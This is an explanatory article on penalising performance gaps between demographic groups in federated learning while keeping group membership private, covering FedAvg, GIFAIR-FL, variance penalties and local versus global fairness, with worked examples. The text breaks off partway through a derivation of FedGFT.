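# Penalising performance gaps between user groups in federated learning without revealing group membership

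## Federated training, group gaps and who holds the group label

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or organisations that hold them. Each participant, or client, computes a change to the model from its own data and sends only that change to a central server, which combines the changes from many clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because the photos people take and the words they type are good training material that people may not want on a company's servers. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes production systems at Google, Apple and Meta, and training that reaches millions of devices.

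A model can perform well on average but badly for a group defined by race, sex, health status or some other sensitive attribute. One remedy is to add the performance gap between groups to the quantity that training minimises. But to compute the gap, somebody has to know who belongs to which group, and people would often rather keep that from the server's operator.

### One round of FedAvg

The standard algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a training round into five steps. The server first picks some of the clients that are available; a phone usually qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. It then sends them the current model, a long list of numbers written θ. Each client k runs stochastic gradient descent on its own examples, which means taking a small batch,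 working out which direction of change in θ would lower the error on that batch, moving a little way in that direction, and repeating. After one or more passes over its data the client has its own version of the model, θ_k. The server collects these versions and replaces the old model with their weighted average:

θ ← Σ_k (n_k / n) θ_k

Here n_k is the number of examples on client k and n is the total. Then the next round begins. Letting clients take many local steps between messages saves communication, which is the scarce resource on phones. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way than when clients sent an update after every step.

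The quantity that FedAvg tries to minimise is

F(θ) = Σ_k p_k F_k(θ), with p_k = n_k / n,

where F_k is the average loss on client k's data and the loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Groups of people appear nowhere in this formula, but they are easy to bring out. Since the weights p_k count examples, F is simply the average loss over every example on every client. The same average, sorted by group, is F(θ) = Σ_g q_g L_g(θ), where q_g is group g's share of all examples and L_g is its average loss. Suppose a group supplies 5% of the examples. Cutting its loss by 0.20 lowers F by 0.010, and so does cutting everyone else's loss by a little over 0.0105. Where the two conflict, a small improvement for the majority outweighs a large one for the minority.

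A group's influence on the trained model depends on its share of the data, which can be lower than its share of users. If a tenth of phone owners type half as much as the rest, they supply about 5% of the examples. Yue, Nouiehed and Al Kontar (2021), in *GIFAIR-FL*, point out that a client with little data gets a small weight p_k and so may end up with a higher error rate. Avent and colleagues add that the system itself can skew the sample. A server that stops waiting once enough phones have responded will over-represent fast, recent phones, and so probably richer owners. Choosing phones while they charge can make the sample depend on whether owners work day or night shifts.

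### Phones and hospitals

Training over phones is the main case of cross-device federated learning. There may be billions of devices, of which the server picks perhaps 50 to 5,000 in each round. A given phone will probably take part only once in training a model, and the server has no lasting identifier for it. 5% or more of the chosen phones can be expected to drop out before they respond. Cross-silo learning involves roughly 2 to 100 organisations, which are nearly always online, can be identified by name and can keep information from the previous round. These figures are from Avent and colleagues. Because of these differences, a protection that needs every client to respond several times is realistic for ten hospitals but hardly so for ten million phones.

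*FairFedMed* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains models to detect glaucoma, using eye images from 16,681 patients treated between 2010 and 2022 at Massachusetts Eye and Ear, a large American eye hospital. Every record has six demographic labels: age, gender, race, ethnicity, preferred language and marital status. The study divides the patients into three simulated hospitals with somewhat different mixes of people. A second part of the dataset takes 10,000 images from each of two existing chest X-ray collections and treats each collection as a separate institution.

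White patients make up 76.9% of the eye dataset, Black patients 14.7% and Asian patients 8.4%; Hispanic patients of any race make up 3.7%. At one simulated site, FedAvg reached an AUC of 78.2 for non-Hispanic patients and 62.7 for Hispanic patients, as one would expect from the weights. (AUC is the chance, in per cent, that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above one without it, so 50 is guesswork.) By race, the order was reversed, with one site reaching 81.5 for Asian patients, 78.6 for Black patients and 71.9 for White patients. A group with a small weight has little influence on training, but the difficulty of its cases also affects how well the model does on it. The Hispanic figure is also uncertain because, with a fifth of the patients held back for testing, each site had only around forty Hispanic patients to test on.

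### One label per client or one per record

Researchers working on phones commonly assume that each client belongs to a single group. Yue and colleagues assign every device to exactly one group and compare the groups' average losses. The group label then describes the phone's owner. If a phone sends the server a loss of 0.7 labelled as group 2, the loss may be harmless, but the label reveals the owner's race or sex. The assumption also does not always hold, as Avent and colleagues note that devices and people often do not correspond one to one, especially outside Western countries.

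A hospital treats patients from many groups, so each patient's record needs its own group label. Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, warn against assuming that a client belongs to only one sensitive group, because one client may hold data from several. The hospital usually knows its patients' labels already, so the remaining question is what the server and the other hospitals can find out. A report that a site has 310 Black patients with an average loss of 0.42 identifies nobody, but small numbers are riskier. An average over one patient is that patient's own loss, and if a site's count for a group goes from 3 to 4 when a known person joins the dataset, the change reveals that person's group.

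When the clients are phones, sending a loss with a group label attached directly discloses something about a person. When the clients are institutions such as hospitals, the same message usually discloses a fact about the institution, so a method that is acceptable among hospitals can be unacceptable on phones.

### Measuring the gap

Three measures of group gaps recur in the literature. For example, suppose a lender's model assesses 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 applicants in group A and 20 in group B would repay. The model approves 50 applicants in group A, of whom 45 would repay, and 20 in group B, of whom 14 would repay.

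| Measure | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, out of all applicants | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
| Approvals, out of all applicants | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Approvals, out of those who would repay | 90% | 70% | 20 points |

Accuracy parity requires P(Ŷ = Y) to be the same in each group, where Y is the true outcome and Ŷ the predicted one. The statistical parity gap is P(Ŷ = 1) in one group minus P(Ŷ = 1) in the other. The equal opportunity gap is the same difference for the true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1).

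The same model thus has a gap of 2, 30 or 20 points, depending on the measure. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would have no accuracy gap or equal opportunity gap, but its statistical parity gap would still be 30 points because the groups repay at different rates. Critics therefore fault statistical parity for ignoring individual merit, as Salazar and colleagues report, though they see a use for it where equal representation is the aim.

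Yue and colleagues argue that accuracy parity is the natural choice in federated learning, because there is no clear sense in which one outcome is "good" for a device. That argument holds for a keyboard predicting the next word, but it is much less convincing for a bank, or for a hospital where missing a case of glaucoma is plainly the worse error. In *Enforcing Fairness in Private Federated Learning*, Rodríguez-Gálvez, Granqvist and colleagues (2021) choose the criterion by task, with equal opportunity where the positive outcome is something people want, such as a loan or a job, and accuracy parity where the outcome has no such meaning.

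One has to choose whom to compare as well as which measure to use. Client fairness means that performance is similar for every client, whatever groups its data contain. Local group fairness means that the gap between groups is small within each client's own data, and global group fairness means that it is small over all clients' data combined. *FedFACT* (2025) defines global and local disparity as the same quantity computed on different distributions. Global disparity is computed on the joint distribution of features, group labels and outcomes, P(X, A, Y), and local disparity on each client's own distribution, P(X, A, Y | K).

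*Global Group Fairness in Federated Learning via Function Tracking* (Rychener, Kuhn and Hu, 2025) gives an example for each of three notions of fairness. Client fairness applies to a program that rates photos, which should perhaps rate a similar share highly on every phone. Local group fairness applies to employers who jointly train a model to rank job applicants, since each may need to avoid racial discrimination in its own hiring. Banks need global group fairness if they want no sex discrimination across the whole population of borrowers. None of the three notions guarantees another, for reasons that depend on how the groups are spread over the clients.

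Terminology varies between papers. Li and colleagues call client fairness "site fairness". *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) uses "client-level fairness" for an equal chance to take part in training and "performance distribution fairness" for similar performance across clients. Rychener and colleagues define client fairness by the distribution of predictions on each client, whereas most others compare accuracy or loss.

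Client fairness is attractive here because it needs no group labels. The server can use each client's loss to give more weight to the clients that do badly. But a score computed over clients can hide a gap between groups. Suppose the model is 90% accurate on 95 phones and 60% accurate on the other five. The standard deviation across phones is about 6.5 points, which may look tolerable. If the owners of those five phones are the only members of a minority group, the gap between groups is 30 points. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues make this objection to relying on similar performance across devices.

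### The penalty and its weight

A fairness regulariser is a term R(θ) that grows with the gap between groups. Training then minimises

F(θ) + λ R(θ)

and λ, the penalty weight, sets how much the gap counts against average performance. With λ = 0 this is ordinary training. Consider a majority with 90% of the data, a minority with 10%, and R equal to the difference between their average losses. Model 1 has a loss of 0.20 for the majority and 0.60 for the minority, so F is 0.24 and the gap is 0.40. Model 2 has losses of 0.25 and 0.35, so F is 0.26 and the gap is 0.10. At λ = 0.05 the totals are 0.260 and 0.265, and Model 1 wins. At λ = 0.10 they are 0.28 and 0.27, and Model 2 wins. The switch comes at λ ≈ 0.067.

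A large λ can also favour a model with a higher overall loss. A third model with a loss of 0.60 for both groups has no gap, so its total stays at 0.60, which is lower than Model 2's once λ exceeds 3.4. The penalty is the same whether the gap closed because the minority gained or because the majority lost, so a smaller gap means little unless the loss or accuracy of each group is reported with it.

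The example uses losses because gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly with θ, but accuracy jumps each time a prediction flips from wrong to right and stays flat in between. Researchers therefore penalise the loss itself or, as Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues do, estimate the gradient from a smooth substitute for the measure they care about.

Whoever computes a step on such a penalty needs to know which group currently has the higher loss and which direction to move θ to narrow the gap. For a penalty over all clients' data, this requires the summed loss, the number of records and the summed gradient for each group. Ordinary FedAvg does not collect any of these totals separately by group.

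### What the server sees

Most of the literature assumes an honest-but-curious server. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) defines this as a server that follows the protocol but tries to learn as much as it can from the messages it receives. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) calls this the assumption behind most deployed federated systems. The assumption rules out a server that alters the model to make clients reveal more. Some work assumes a stronger opponent, such as the server in *RESFL* (2025), which may also collude with some of the clients.

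Phone owners cannot easily check the assumption that the server is honest, and Daly and colleagues list verifying server-side privacy guarantees among the main obstacles to wider use of federated learning. The newest approach relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that keeps its working data secret even from the machine's owner and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes a production deployment that runs model training and evaluation inside such environments on the server.

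Attribute inference means working out a person's sensitive attribute. *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (2024) models each record as a set of public attributes plus one sensitive attribute, which the attacker tries to infer from what the client sends. Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the training data. The terms are easy to confuse because "group membership" is the target of attribute inference. For example, a server that receives an update from a phone already knows that the phone took part in training, but it may not know the owner's group.

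Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' messages. In the simplest form that Bonawitz and colleagues describe, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its message and the other subtracts. For example, three clients hold 3, 8 and 1, and all arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits count. If the pairs agree on 40, 75 and 20, the clients send 18, 88 and 6. Each of these looks random by itself, but they add up to 112, which is 12 modulo 100, the true sum. The full protocol adds steps that allow up to a third of the clients to drop out. With about a thousand clients each sending a million 16-bit numbers, it increases the data sent by a factor of 1.73. The server still learns the exact sum, so if only one client contributes a non-zero value, the server learns that value.

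Differential privacy limits what any output can reveal about one person. A randomised procedure m is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ only in one person's data and for any set G of possible outputs,

P(m(d) ∈ G) ≤ e^ε · P(m(d′) ∈ G) + δ.

If a result has a 10% chance without someone's data, it has at most a 27% chance with that data when ε = 1 and δ is negligible, and at most about an 11% chance when ε = 0.1. In training, the usual method is to shrink any contribution above a fixed size and then add random noise to the sum. In local differential privacy, each client adds noise before sending its contribution, so clients don't have to trust the server, but this generally reduces accuracy much more than adding noise once to the total.

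The privacy guarantee also depends on whose data differ between d and d′. Avent and colleagues define the federated version by adding or removing all of one client's records. When the clients are phones, that means one person's records. The same definition applied to hospitals would require hiding whether a whole hospital took part, which is a different and much stronger guarantee than hiding one patient. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues start from the finding that the noise lowers accuracy most for under-represented groups, so the protection can widen the gap that the penalty is meant to close.

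### Why the penalty and the privacy conflict

The penalty uses group statistics, which can expose group membership. Avent and colleagues note more generally that differentially private learning tries to obscure what identifies individuals, while fairness often requires knowing which sensitive group they belong to. Salazar and colleagues note that clients may have to share more with the server to make the model fair, which increases the risk to privacy.

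How severe the conflict is depends on who holds the group label and how many people share it. A phone that reports under a group heading reveals its owner's group unless something hides which heading it used. A hospital's group totals reveal little when each covers hundreds of patients, but they can expose members of small groups. Those groups also count for least in F, so they have the most to gain from a penalty. Adding noise to the totals hides individuals but distorts small groups' totals proportionally more. Random error with a standard deviation of 10 on a head count is 0.2% of a group of 5,000 and 20% of a group of 50.

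## Penalising differences in loss between groups of clients

In GIFAIR-FL, Yue and colleagues assume that each client belongs to only one group, so a single number from each client, its loss, is enough to compute the gaps between groups.

### From a penalty to client weights

Let there be d groups, and let |A_i| be the number of clients in group i. The group's loss is the plain average over its clients,

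L_i(θ) = (1 / |A_i|) Σ_{k in group i} F_k(θ),

and GIFAIR-FL minimises

H(θ) = Σ_k p_k F_k(θ) + λ Σ_{i<j} |L_i(θ) − L_j(θ)|.

The second sum runs over every pair of groups, so it has one term when there are two groups and six when there are four. Unlike the average loss, the penalty counts all clients in a group equally, so a phone owner who types little affects the group's loss as much as one who types all day.

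The penalty turns out to be a change in the clients' weights. An absolute difference is the difference itself times its sign,

|L_i − L_j| = sign(L_i − L_j) · (L_i − L_j),

where the sign is +1, −1 or, for a tie, 0. Now collect all the terms that contain one group's loss. Every other group contributes +1 if its loss is lower and −1 if its loss is higher. For a client k in group s_k these add up to

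r_k = Σ_{j ≠ s_k} sign(L_{s_k} − L_j),

which is the number of groups doing better than the client's own group minus the number doing worse. Client k's loss makes up a 1/|A| share of its group's loss, where |A| is the size of that group. It therefore enters H with the coefficient p_k + λ r_k / |A|, and the whole objective becomes

H(θ) = Σ_k p_k · (1 + λ r_k / (p_k |A|)) · F_k(θ).

This is the FedAvg objective with each client's loss multiplied by 1 + λ r_k / (p_k |A|). With two groups, r_k is +1 for the group with the higher loss and −1 for the other. With d groups, r_k falls in steps of two from d − 1 for the group with the highest loss to −(d − 1) for the group with the lowest.

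Since r_k depends only on how the groups rank, a gap of 0.01 produces the same weights as a gap of 1. The penalty also leaves the total weight unchanged, because each pair of groups contributes +1 to one group and −1 to the other.

### How large λ can be

Yue and colleagues illustrate the weights with four groups of ten clients. If all 40 clients hold the same amount of data, p_k is 1/40, p_k |A| is 1/4, and the multiplier is 1 + 4λ r_k.

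| Group, by loss | r_k | Multiplier at λ = 0.05 | Multiplier at λ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Second | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Third | −1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Lowest | −3 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

At λ = 0.10 the best-off group has a negative weight, and gradient descent would change θ so as to raise the loss of those ten clients. Worsening the best-off group also shrinks the penalty, and once λ is large enough this effect outweighs the group's share in the average loss. To rule it out, Yue and colleagues require

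λ < min_k p_k |A| / (d − 1),

which is 1/12 in the example.

Below this cap, every client's weight is positive however the groups rank. Raising some clients' losses without lowering anyone else's therefore always increases H, so at the exact minimum of H, no client's loss can be reduced without raising another's. The cap also keeps the problem tractable. If each client's loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), H is convex too, because it is the largest of a finite number of weighted sums whose weights are all positive.

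But the cap also limits how much the penalty can raise a group's weight. A group's total weight is its share of the data plus λ r_k, and λ(d − 1) has to stay below the smallest group's share, so no group's weight can more than double. If a minority supplies 5% of the data, its weight stays under 10%, and the majority's loss keeps over 90% of the weight. Minimax training, by contrast, can put all the weight on the worst-off group.

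When two groups swap rank, their r_k values change abruptly by 2. If the second and third groups in the table trade places at λ = 0.05, the multiplier for one group's clients drops from 1.2 to 0.8, and the other group's rises from 0.8 to 1.2. H stays continuous because the penalty for that pair is zero when their losses are equal, but its slope jumps. Two groups with nearly equal losses can therefore swap weights from one round to the next because of tiny differences in loss.

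### One round of GIFAIR-FL

The server picks each client k with probability p_k and sends it the model and one extra number, λ r_k / (p_k |A|). The client adds 1 to this number, multiplies all its gradients by the result and otherwise trains as in FedAvg. It then returns its model θ_k and its loss. The server averages the models, averages the losses within each group, ranks the groups and computes the multipliers for the next round. The multipliers stay fixed while clients train because clients don't have access to the other groups' losses.

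The resulting ranks are only estimates. H compares the groups' losses under the shared model, but the server receives F_k(θ_k), the loss of the client's own model after local training but before averaging. A client with unusual data may have a low loss under θ_k and a high one again once the server averages its model with the others. A minority group can therefore seem better off than it is. Yue and colleagues note that the server could get exact ranks by sending out the averaged model and collecting the clients' losses on it, but this would add another exchange to every round.

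Sampling adds a second error. The formula for L_i covers every client in the group, but the server receives losses only from the clients it picked. In one of the experiments below, it picks ten of 200 devices per round and the smallest group has 40 devices, so it typically receives about two losses from that group. Older losses can replace the missing ones when the clients are ten hospitals that take part every time, but not when they are phones that each take part only once.

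The convergence theorems assume exact ranks. For strongly convex losses (those that curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount), Yue and colleagues state that the distance from the minimum of H shrinks like E²/T, where E is the number of local steps per round and T is the total number of steps. For other losses, they show that training approaches a point where the gradient of H is zero, at a rate of (E − 1) log(T + 1) / √T. However, the first bound as printed levels off above zero unless the clients' data are alike. One of its terms is a measure of how much the clients' data differ, divided by the step size. The step size shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so this term grows as fast as T. The proofs also treat each client's weighted loss as smooth, but it is smooth only until the ranking changes.

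### Results on plays and handwriting

Yue and colleagues tested GIFAIR-FL on Shakespeare's plays. Each speaking role is a client, and a recurrent neural network reads 80 characters of text and predicts the next one. They used 25 male and 10 female roles, with more text per male role, and ran each experiment five times. The comparison includes q-FFL, which gives clients with high losses more weight, and Ditto, which lets each client keep a personal model close to the shared one. GIFAIR-FL also has a personal version, in which each client k keeps its own model θ_k and the penalty compares the losses of these models. Clients already report these losses after local training, so no extra exchange is necessary.

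| Method | Male roles, accuracy (%) | Female roles, accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 72.95 | 40.39 | 32.56 |
| q-FFL | 67.14 | 43.26 | 23.88 |
| Ditto | 74.19 | 45.73 | 28.46 |
| GIFAIR-FL, shared model | 67.42 | 52.04 | 15.38 |
| GIFAIR-FL, personal models | 73.95 | 54.88 | 19.07 |

With a shared model, the gap narrowed by 17.18 points. Female roles gained 11.65 points and male roles lost 5.53, so about a third of the narrowing came from worse predictions for men. The spread between runs, at most 1.7 points for these figures, is too small to explain that loss. Yue and colleagues write that the boost to the worst-off group "did not affect the performance of other groups", but this holds only for the personal models, where male accuracy ended a point above FedAvg's. If each role counts equally, the shared model's average accuracy fell from about 63.7% to 63.0%, so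 the penalty mainly moved accuracy from one group to the other.

The second test used images of handwritten characters on 200 devices. Group 1 had 60 devices with capital letters and digits, group 2 had 100 with lowercase letters and digits, and group 3 had 40 with all three kinds of character. TERM is another method that gives high losses more weight. Two of the gaps that Yue and colleagues report do not match the accuracies they give.

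| Method | Group 1 (%) | Group 2 (%) | Group 3 (%) | Gap from the accuracies | Gap as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 79.72 | 90.93 | 80.21 | 11.21 | 11.21 |
| TERM | 81.29 | 88.08 | 81.84 | 6.79 | 6.79 |
| Ditto | 82.37 | 92.05 | 83.03 | 9.68 | 9.02 |
| GIFAIR-FL, shared model | 83.41 | 88.29 | 84.37 | 4.88 | 6.07 |
| GIFAIR-FL, personal models | 83.96 | 91.05 | 84.98 | 7.09 | 7.09 |

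Ditto's printed gap is the difference between groups 2 and 3, although group 1 did worse. The shared model's printed gap is 6.07, but no two of its accuracies differ by that amount, so either the gap or one of the accuracies is a misprint. The shared model has the smallest gap whether we use the printed figure or calculate it from the accuracies. Compared with FedAvg, it gained 3.69 points in group 1 and 4.16 in group 3 but lost 2.64 in group 2, though that loss is close to the spread between runs. The personal models have a slightly larger gap than TERM but are more accurate in every group.

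Neither test involves people who share a sensitive attribute. The Shakespeare groups are fictional characters, all written by one man, and the handwriting groups were assembled for the test. The tests do show that the reweighting helps a group with less data, but it hurts the largest group when everyone must use the same model.

GIFAIR-FL can also treat every client as its own group, which makes it a method for client fairness. On 500 devices with handwritten characters, the standard deviation of accuracy across devices fell from 11.1 points to 5.2, and mean accuracy rose from 80.4% to 83.2%. *GLOCALFAIR* (Meerza, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared its own method with GIFAIR-FL used for client fairness. GIFAIR-FL reduced the difference between the best and the worst client from 13.5 to 7.7 points on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, from 34.6 to 11.4 on census income records, and from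 22.2 to 10.1 on a second set of faces. Overall accuracy fell by 1.1 to 3.1 points.

Demographic gaps shrank less. On CelebA, the gap between men and women, as measured by Meerza and colleagues, fell from 0.45 under FedAvg to 0.30 under GIFAIR-FL. Two methods that target such gaps directly reached 0.16 and 0.21, and Meerza and colleagues' own method reached 0.09. Making performance more equal across clients helps demographic groups somewhat, but it is a poor substitute for comparing the groups themselves.

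### Levelling down

Yue and colleagues also trained the shared Shakespeare model with a range of λ values. The gap between male and female roles kept shrinking as λ grew, but beyond a certain point female accuracy stayed flat and male accuracy dropped considerably, so the gap narrowed only because the model did worse on male roles. Someone who tuned λ on the gap alone would choose one of those models. Yue and colleagues recommend a moderate λ and explain that near the cap the multipliers of the better-off clients approach zero, so those clients' data hardly influence training.

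This does not contradict the fact that, below the cap, H rises whenever some clients lose and none gain, because that fact concerns training losses and the experiment measured accuracy on test data. With multipliers close to zero on one side, a tiny improvement in the female training loss can outweigh a large deterioration in the male one, yet may not produce even one extra correct prediction.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call such an outcome levelling down. They are concerned with losses for the better-off group that the worse-off group's gain does not require. The 5.53 points that male roles lost in the main experiment are not clearly levelling down, since a single model may have had to give up some accuracy on men to gain 11.65 points on women. The further drop at high λ is clearly levelling down. The personal models complicate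 the first case because they did better than the shared model on both groups, so clients that could keep their own model could avoid the trade-off, even if it was unavoidable for a single model.

The objection is strongest where accuracy is valuable in itself. If a hospital equalises cancer detection by missing more cancers in the group it used to serve well, those patients are worse off and nobody benefits. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that this kind of equality fails to show people equal concern and does nothing for the disadvantaged groups fairness methods are meant to help. They consider possible justifications for it and conclude that few apply in practice. They would rather set a minimum standard for each group than penalise the difference between groups.

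Levelling down also occurs outside federated learning. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) describes it in threshold optimisation, which adjusts a finished model's decision cut-offs. The adjusted models met their fairness constraint because results worsened by a similar amount in every group. An audit that published only the gap between groups would have recorded an improvement in fairness, even though the model had become worse for everyone.

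A different criticism is that GIFAIR-FL compares losses even though some clients' data are harder to predict than others', whatever the model. Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026), in *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, point out that if all clients have the same loss, it can be no lower than the lowest loss achievable for the client with the hardest data. For example, if the lowest achievable loss is 0.10 on hospital A's sharp scans and 0.40 on hospital B's blurry ones, equal losses mean a loss of at least 0.40 at both hospitals, which is at least four times what A could have had.

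Erraji and colleagues therefore compare how far each client's loss is above its own best loss. If the shared model has a loss of 0.25 at A and 0.45 at B, a penalty on loss differences gives more weight to B. But A's loss is 0.15 above its best and B's is only 0.05 above, so a penalty on differences in these distances gives more weight to A. Their algorithm, EAGLE, penalises the variance of the distances. In the two-client case with λ = 1, its multipliers would be 1.4 for A and 0.6 for B.

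This removes one cause of levelling down, but not all of them. Erraji and colleagues find that above a certain λ, their penalty stops helping the clients furthest from their best loss and only lowers overall performance. Their measure also requires each client to estimate its best loss from its own data. A hospital can do this, but a model can fit the few dozen examples on a phone almost perfectly, which makes the estimate much too low. The method also treats B's higher loss as unavoidable, even if B's scans are blurry because it serves a poor district and has old machines. That is reasonable for comparing how much hospitals benefit from cooperating, but for comparing groups of patients it may build an existing disadvantage into the target.

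### Penalising the variance across clients

GIFAIR-FL's penalty pushes with the same force whether a gap is large or small. A squared penalty does not. Kharaghani, Dadras and Löfstedt (2025), in *FAIRVAR*, study the objective

F(θ) + (λ / 2K) Σ_k (F_k(θ) − F(θ))²,

where K is the number of clients and F is now the plain average of their losses. They credit it to Ling, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *FedFDP*, who combined fairness with differential privacy and limited the size of the losses that clients upload, so that protecting them costs less privacy.

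The gradient of this objective is the average of the clients' gradients, each multiplied by 1 + λ(F_k − F). With λ = 1, two clients with losses of 0.3 and 0.7 get multipliers of 0.8 and 1.2. Once their losses reach 0.49 and 0.51, the multipliers are 0.99 and 1.01. The multipliers don't jump when two clients swap places, but the pressure to equalise their losses weakens as the gap closes. Unlike GIFAIR-FL, this method has no safe limit on λ that can be set in advance. At λ = 10, the largest value that Kharaghani and colleagues tried, any client whose loss is more than 0.1 below the average has a negative multiplier.

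They also propose a second penalty, on differences between the clients' gradients:

F(θ) + (γ / 2K) Σ_k ‖∇F_k(θ) − ∇F(θ)‖²,

where γ is the penalty weight. A client's gradient indicates how it would change the model to suit its own data. If all the gradients agree and their average is zero, then each of them is zero, and no client could lower its loss by a small change to the model. Like EAGLE, this penalty targets what each client could still gain and leaves the level of its loss alone.

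Clients send more data than in FedAvg. For the loss penalty, each client sends its updated model, its loss and its full gradient, and the server returns the average loss and gradient for use in the next round. The gradient has as many numbers as the model, so the upload roughly doubles. The gradient penalty needs the same messages without the loss. A more exact variant of each method collects the current averages before clients update their models, which requires a second exchange per round. In the algorithms as Kharaghani and colleagues describe them, clients also take only one gradient step per round, which loses the reduction in communication that FedAvg gets from many local steps. A few organisations can manage this much communication, but it is a heavy load for phones.

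The experiments divided four image collections unevenly among 50 or 100 clients, with five runs each, and measured the variance of accuracy across clients. The penalty on losses had little effect. In the most uneven split of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the variance was 1.14, compared with 1.16 under FedAvg, a difference smaller than the standard errors. The penalty on gradients lowered the variance to 0.73 and raised mean accuracy from 90.29% to 92.18%. In the most uneven split of Tiny ImageNet, a harder collection, the gradient penalty raised accuracy by three percentage points, but the variance rose slightly from 0.47 to 0.52. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the methods were indistinguishable except for minimax training, which had a higher variance.

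The model that minimises F has the lowest average training loss by definition, so adding a penalty cannot lower that average. The gains in mean accuracy, here and in the handwriting tests of Yue and colleagues, must therefore come from better optimisation, from differences between training and test data, or from weighting clients differently in the score than in F. Kharaghani and colleagues prove that the variance of the losses is no larger at the exact minimum of the loss-variance objective than at the minimum of F. Any penalty is likewise no larger at the exact minimum of the objective that includes it, but this does not show which clients' losses have changed.

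The variance penalty is also limited as a way to reduce gaps between groups of people, because it gives extra weight to any client with a high loss, whether the owner belongs to a badly served minority or to the majority and has messy data. The experiments did not measure demographic gaps, and every client took part in every round.

### What the GIFAIR-FL server must know

| Information | Purpose | Already part of FedAvg? |
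|---|---|---|
| The group of each client | Averaging losses by group and choosing each client's r_k | No |
| The number of clients in each group | Computing L_i and the multipliers | No |
| Each client's loss after local training | Ranking the groups | No |
| Each client's share of the examples, p_k | Selecting clients and computing the multipliers | Yes |
| Each client's trained model | Averaging the models | Yes |

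The first row is the sensitive one. The method cannot start without a list that assigns each client to a group, so the server does not have to infer anyone's group. If phones are grouped by ethnicity, the list records their owners' ethnicity. A server in cross-device training usually has no lasting identifier for a phone, so in practice each phone would have to attach its group to every loss it reports.

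Yue and colleagues include one privacy measure. The server sends each client only the product λ r_k / (p_k |A|), so that the client cannot read off the group sizes or the ranking. This protects clients from one another but not from the server. The protection between clients is also incomplete, because when there are only two groups, a client can tell from the sign of the product whether its group currently has the higher loss.

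The server collects much more than it needs for the ranking, which depends only on each group's average loss. It could obtain these averages from encrypted sums without seeing the list or any single client's loss. The variance penalty needs only the average loss and the average gradient across all clients, with no groups, although clients in the published algorithm send their individual values. Neither approach can represent a hospital whose patients come from several groups, because each gives the hospital a single loss and a single weight.

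## Penalising gaps between groups spread across many clients

A hospital that treats patients from several groups can compute the performance gap between them on its own records and add that gap to its training loss. The server could then average the hospitals' models as in FedAvg, without collecting group statistics. But a model can have no gap at any single hospital and still have a large one over all hospitals together.

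### Equal rates in each department, unequal rates overall

*Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a college with two departments, each of which is a client.

| Department | Women applying | Women accepted | Men applying | Men accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20% | 10 | 20% |
| B | 10 | 80% | 90 | 80% |
| Both | 100 | 26% | 100 | 74% |

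Each department accepts women and men at the same rate, so its statistical parity gap is zero. Yet the college accepts 26% of women and 74% of men, because most women apply to the department that rejects most applicants. Wang and colleagues treat this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the parts differs from the pattern in the whole. A penalty on the departments' gaps would be zero from the start and have no effect.

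The global gap can also be zero when local gaps are large. *Demystifying Local & Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Hamman and Dutta, 2023) describes a loan model that approves only men at one client and only women at another. If each client has as many men as women, the overall approval rate is 50% for both sexes, so the global gap is zero. Wang and colleagues prove that every local gap can be zero while the global gap is almost as large as possible, and vice versa.

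Hamman and Dutta measure disparity as the information, in bits, that a decision gives about a person's sex. They split global disparity into unique and redundant parts, and local disparity into unique and masked parts. Unique disparity comes from decisions that favour one sex at every client, so it counts towards both. Redundant disparity arises when the sexes are concentrated at different clients and the model favours some clients over others, as in the admissions table. Masked disparity arises when clients favour opposite sexes and the effects cancel out globally. Penalising local gaps therefore leaves redundant disparity in place, and penalising the global gap leaves masked disparity.

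Local penalties are enough when the clients are similar. Wang and colleagues prove that if no client's gap exceeds α, then

global gap ≤ α + β, with β = max_k |r_k / r − 1|.

For statistical parity, r_k is the ratio of women to men at client k and r is the ratio over all clients. For equal opportunity, both ratios count only people whose true outcome is positive. If two equally large departments had 52% and 48% women among their applicants, β would be about 0.083, so closing the local gaps would leave a global gap of at most 8.3 points, although the largest gap actually possible is 4 points. In the admissions table, r is 1 and the ratio in Department A is 9, so β is 8, which is useless as a bound because no gap can exceed 1.

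### How FedGFT splits the global gap

Wang and colleagues' own method, FedGFT, penalises the global gap directly by splitting it into one term per client. Let a_k be the share of client k's records that belong to accepted women and c_k the share that belong to accepted men. Let b and d be the shares of women and men in all clients' data together. Client k's term is

G_k = a_k / b − c_k / d,

and the average of these terms, weighted by each client's share of the records p_k, is the global gap with its sign:

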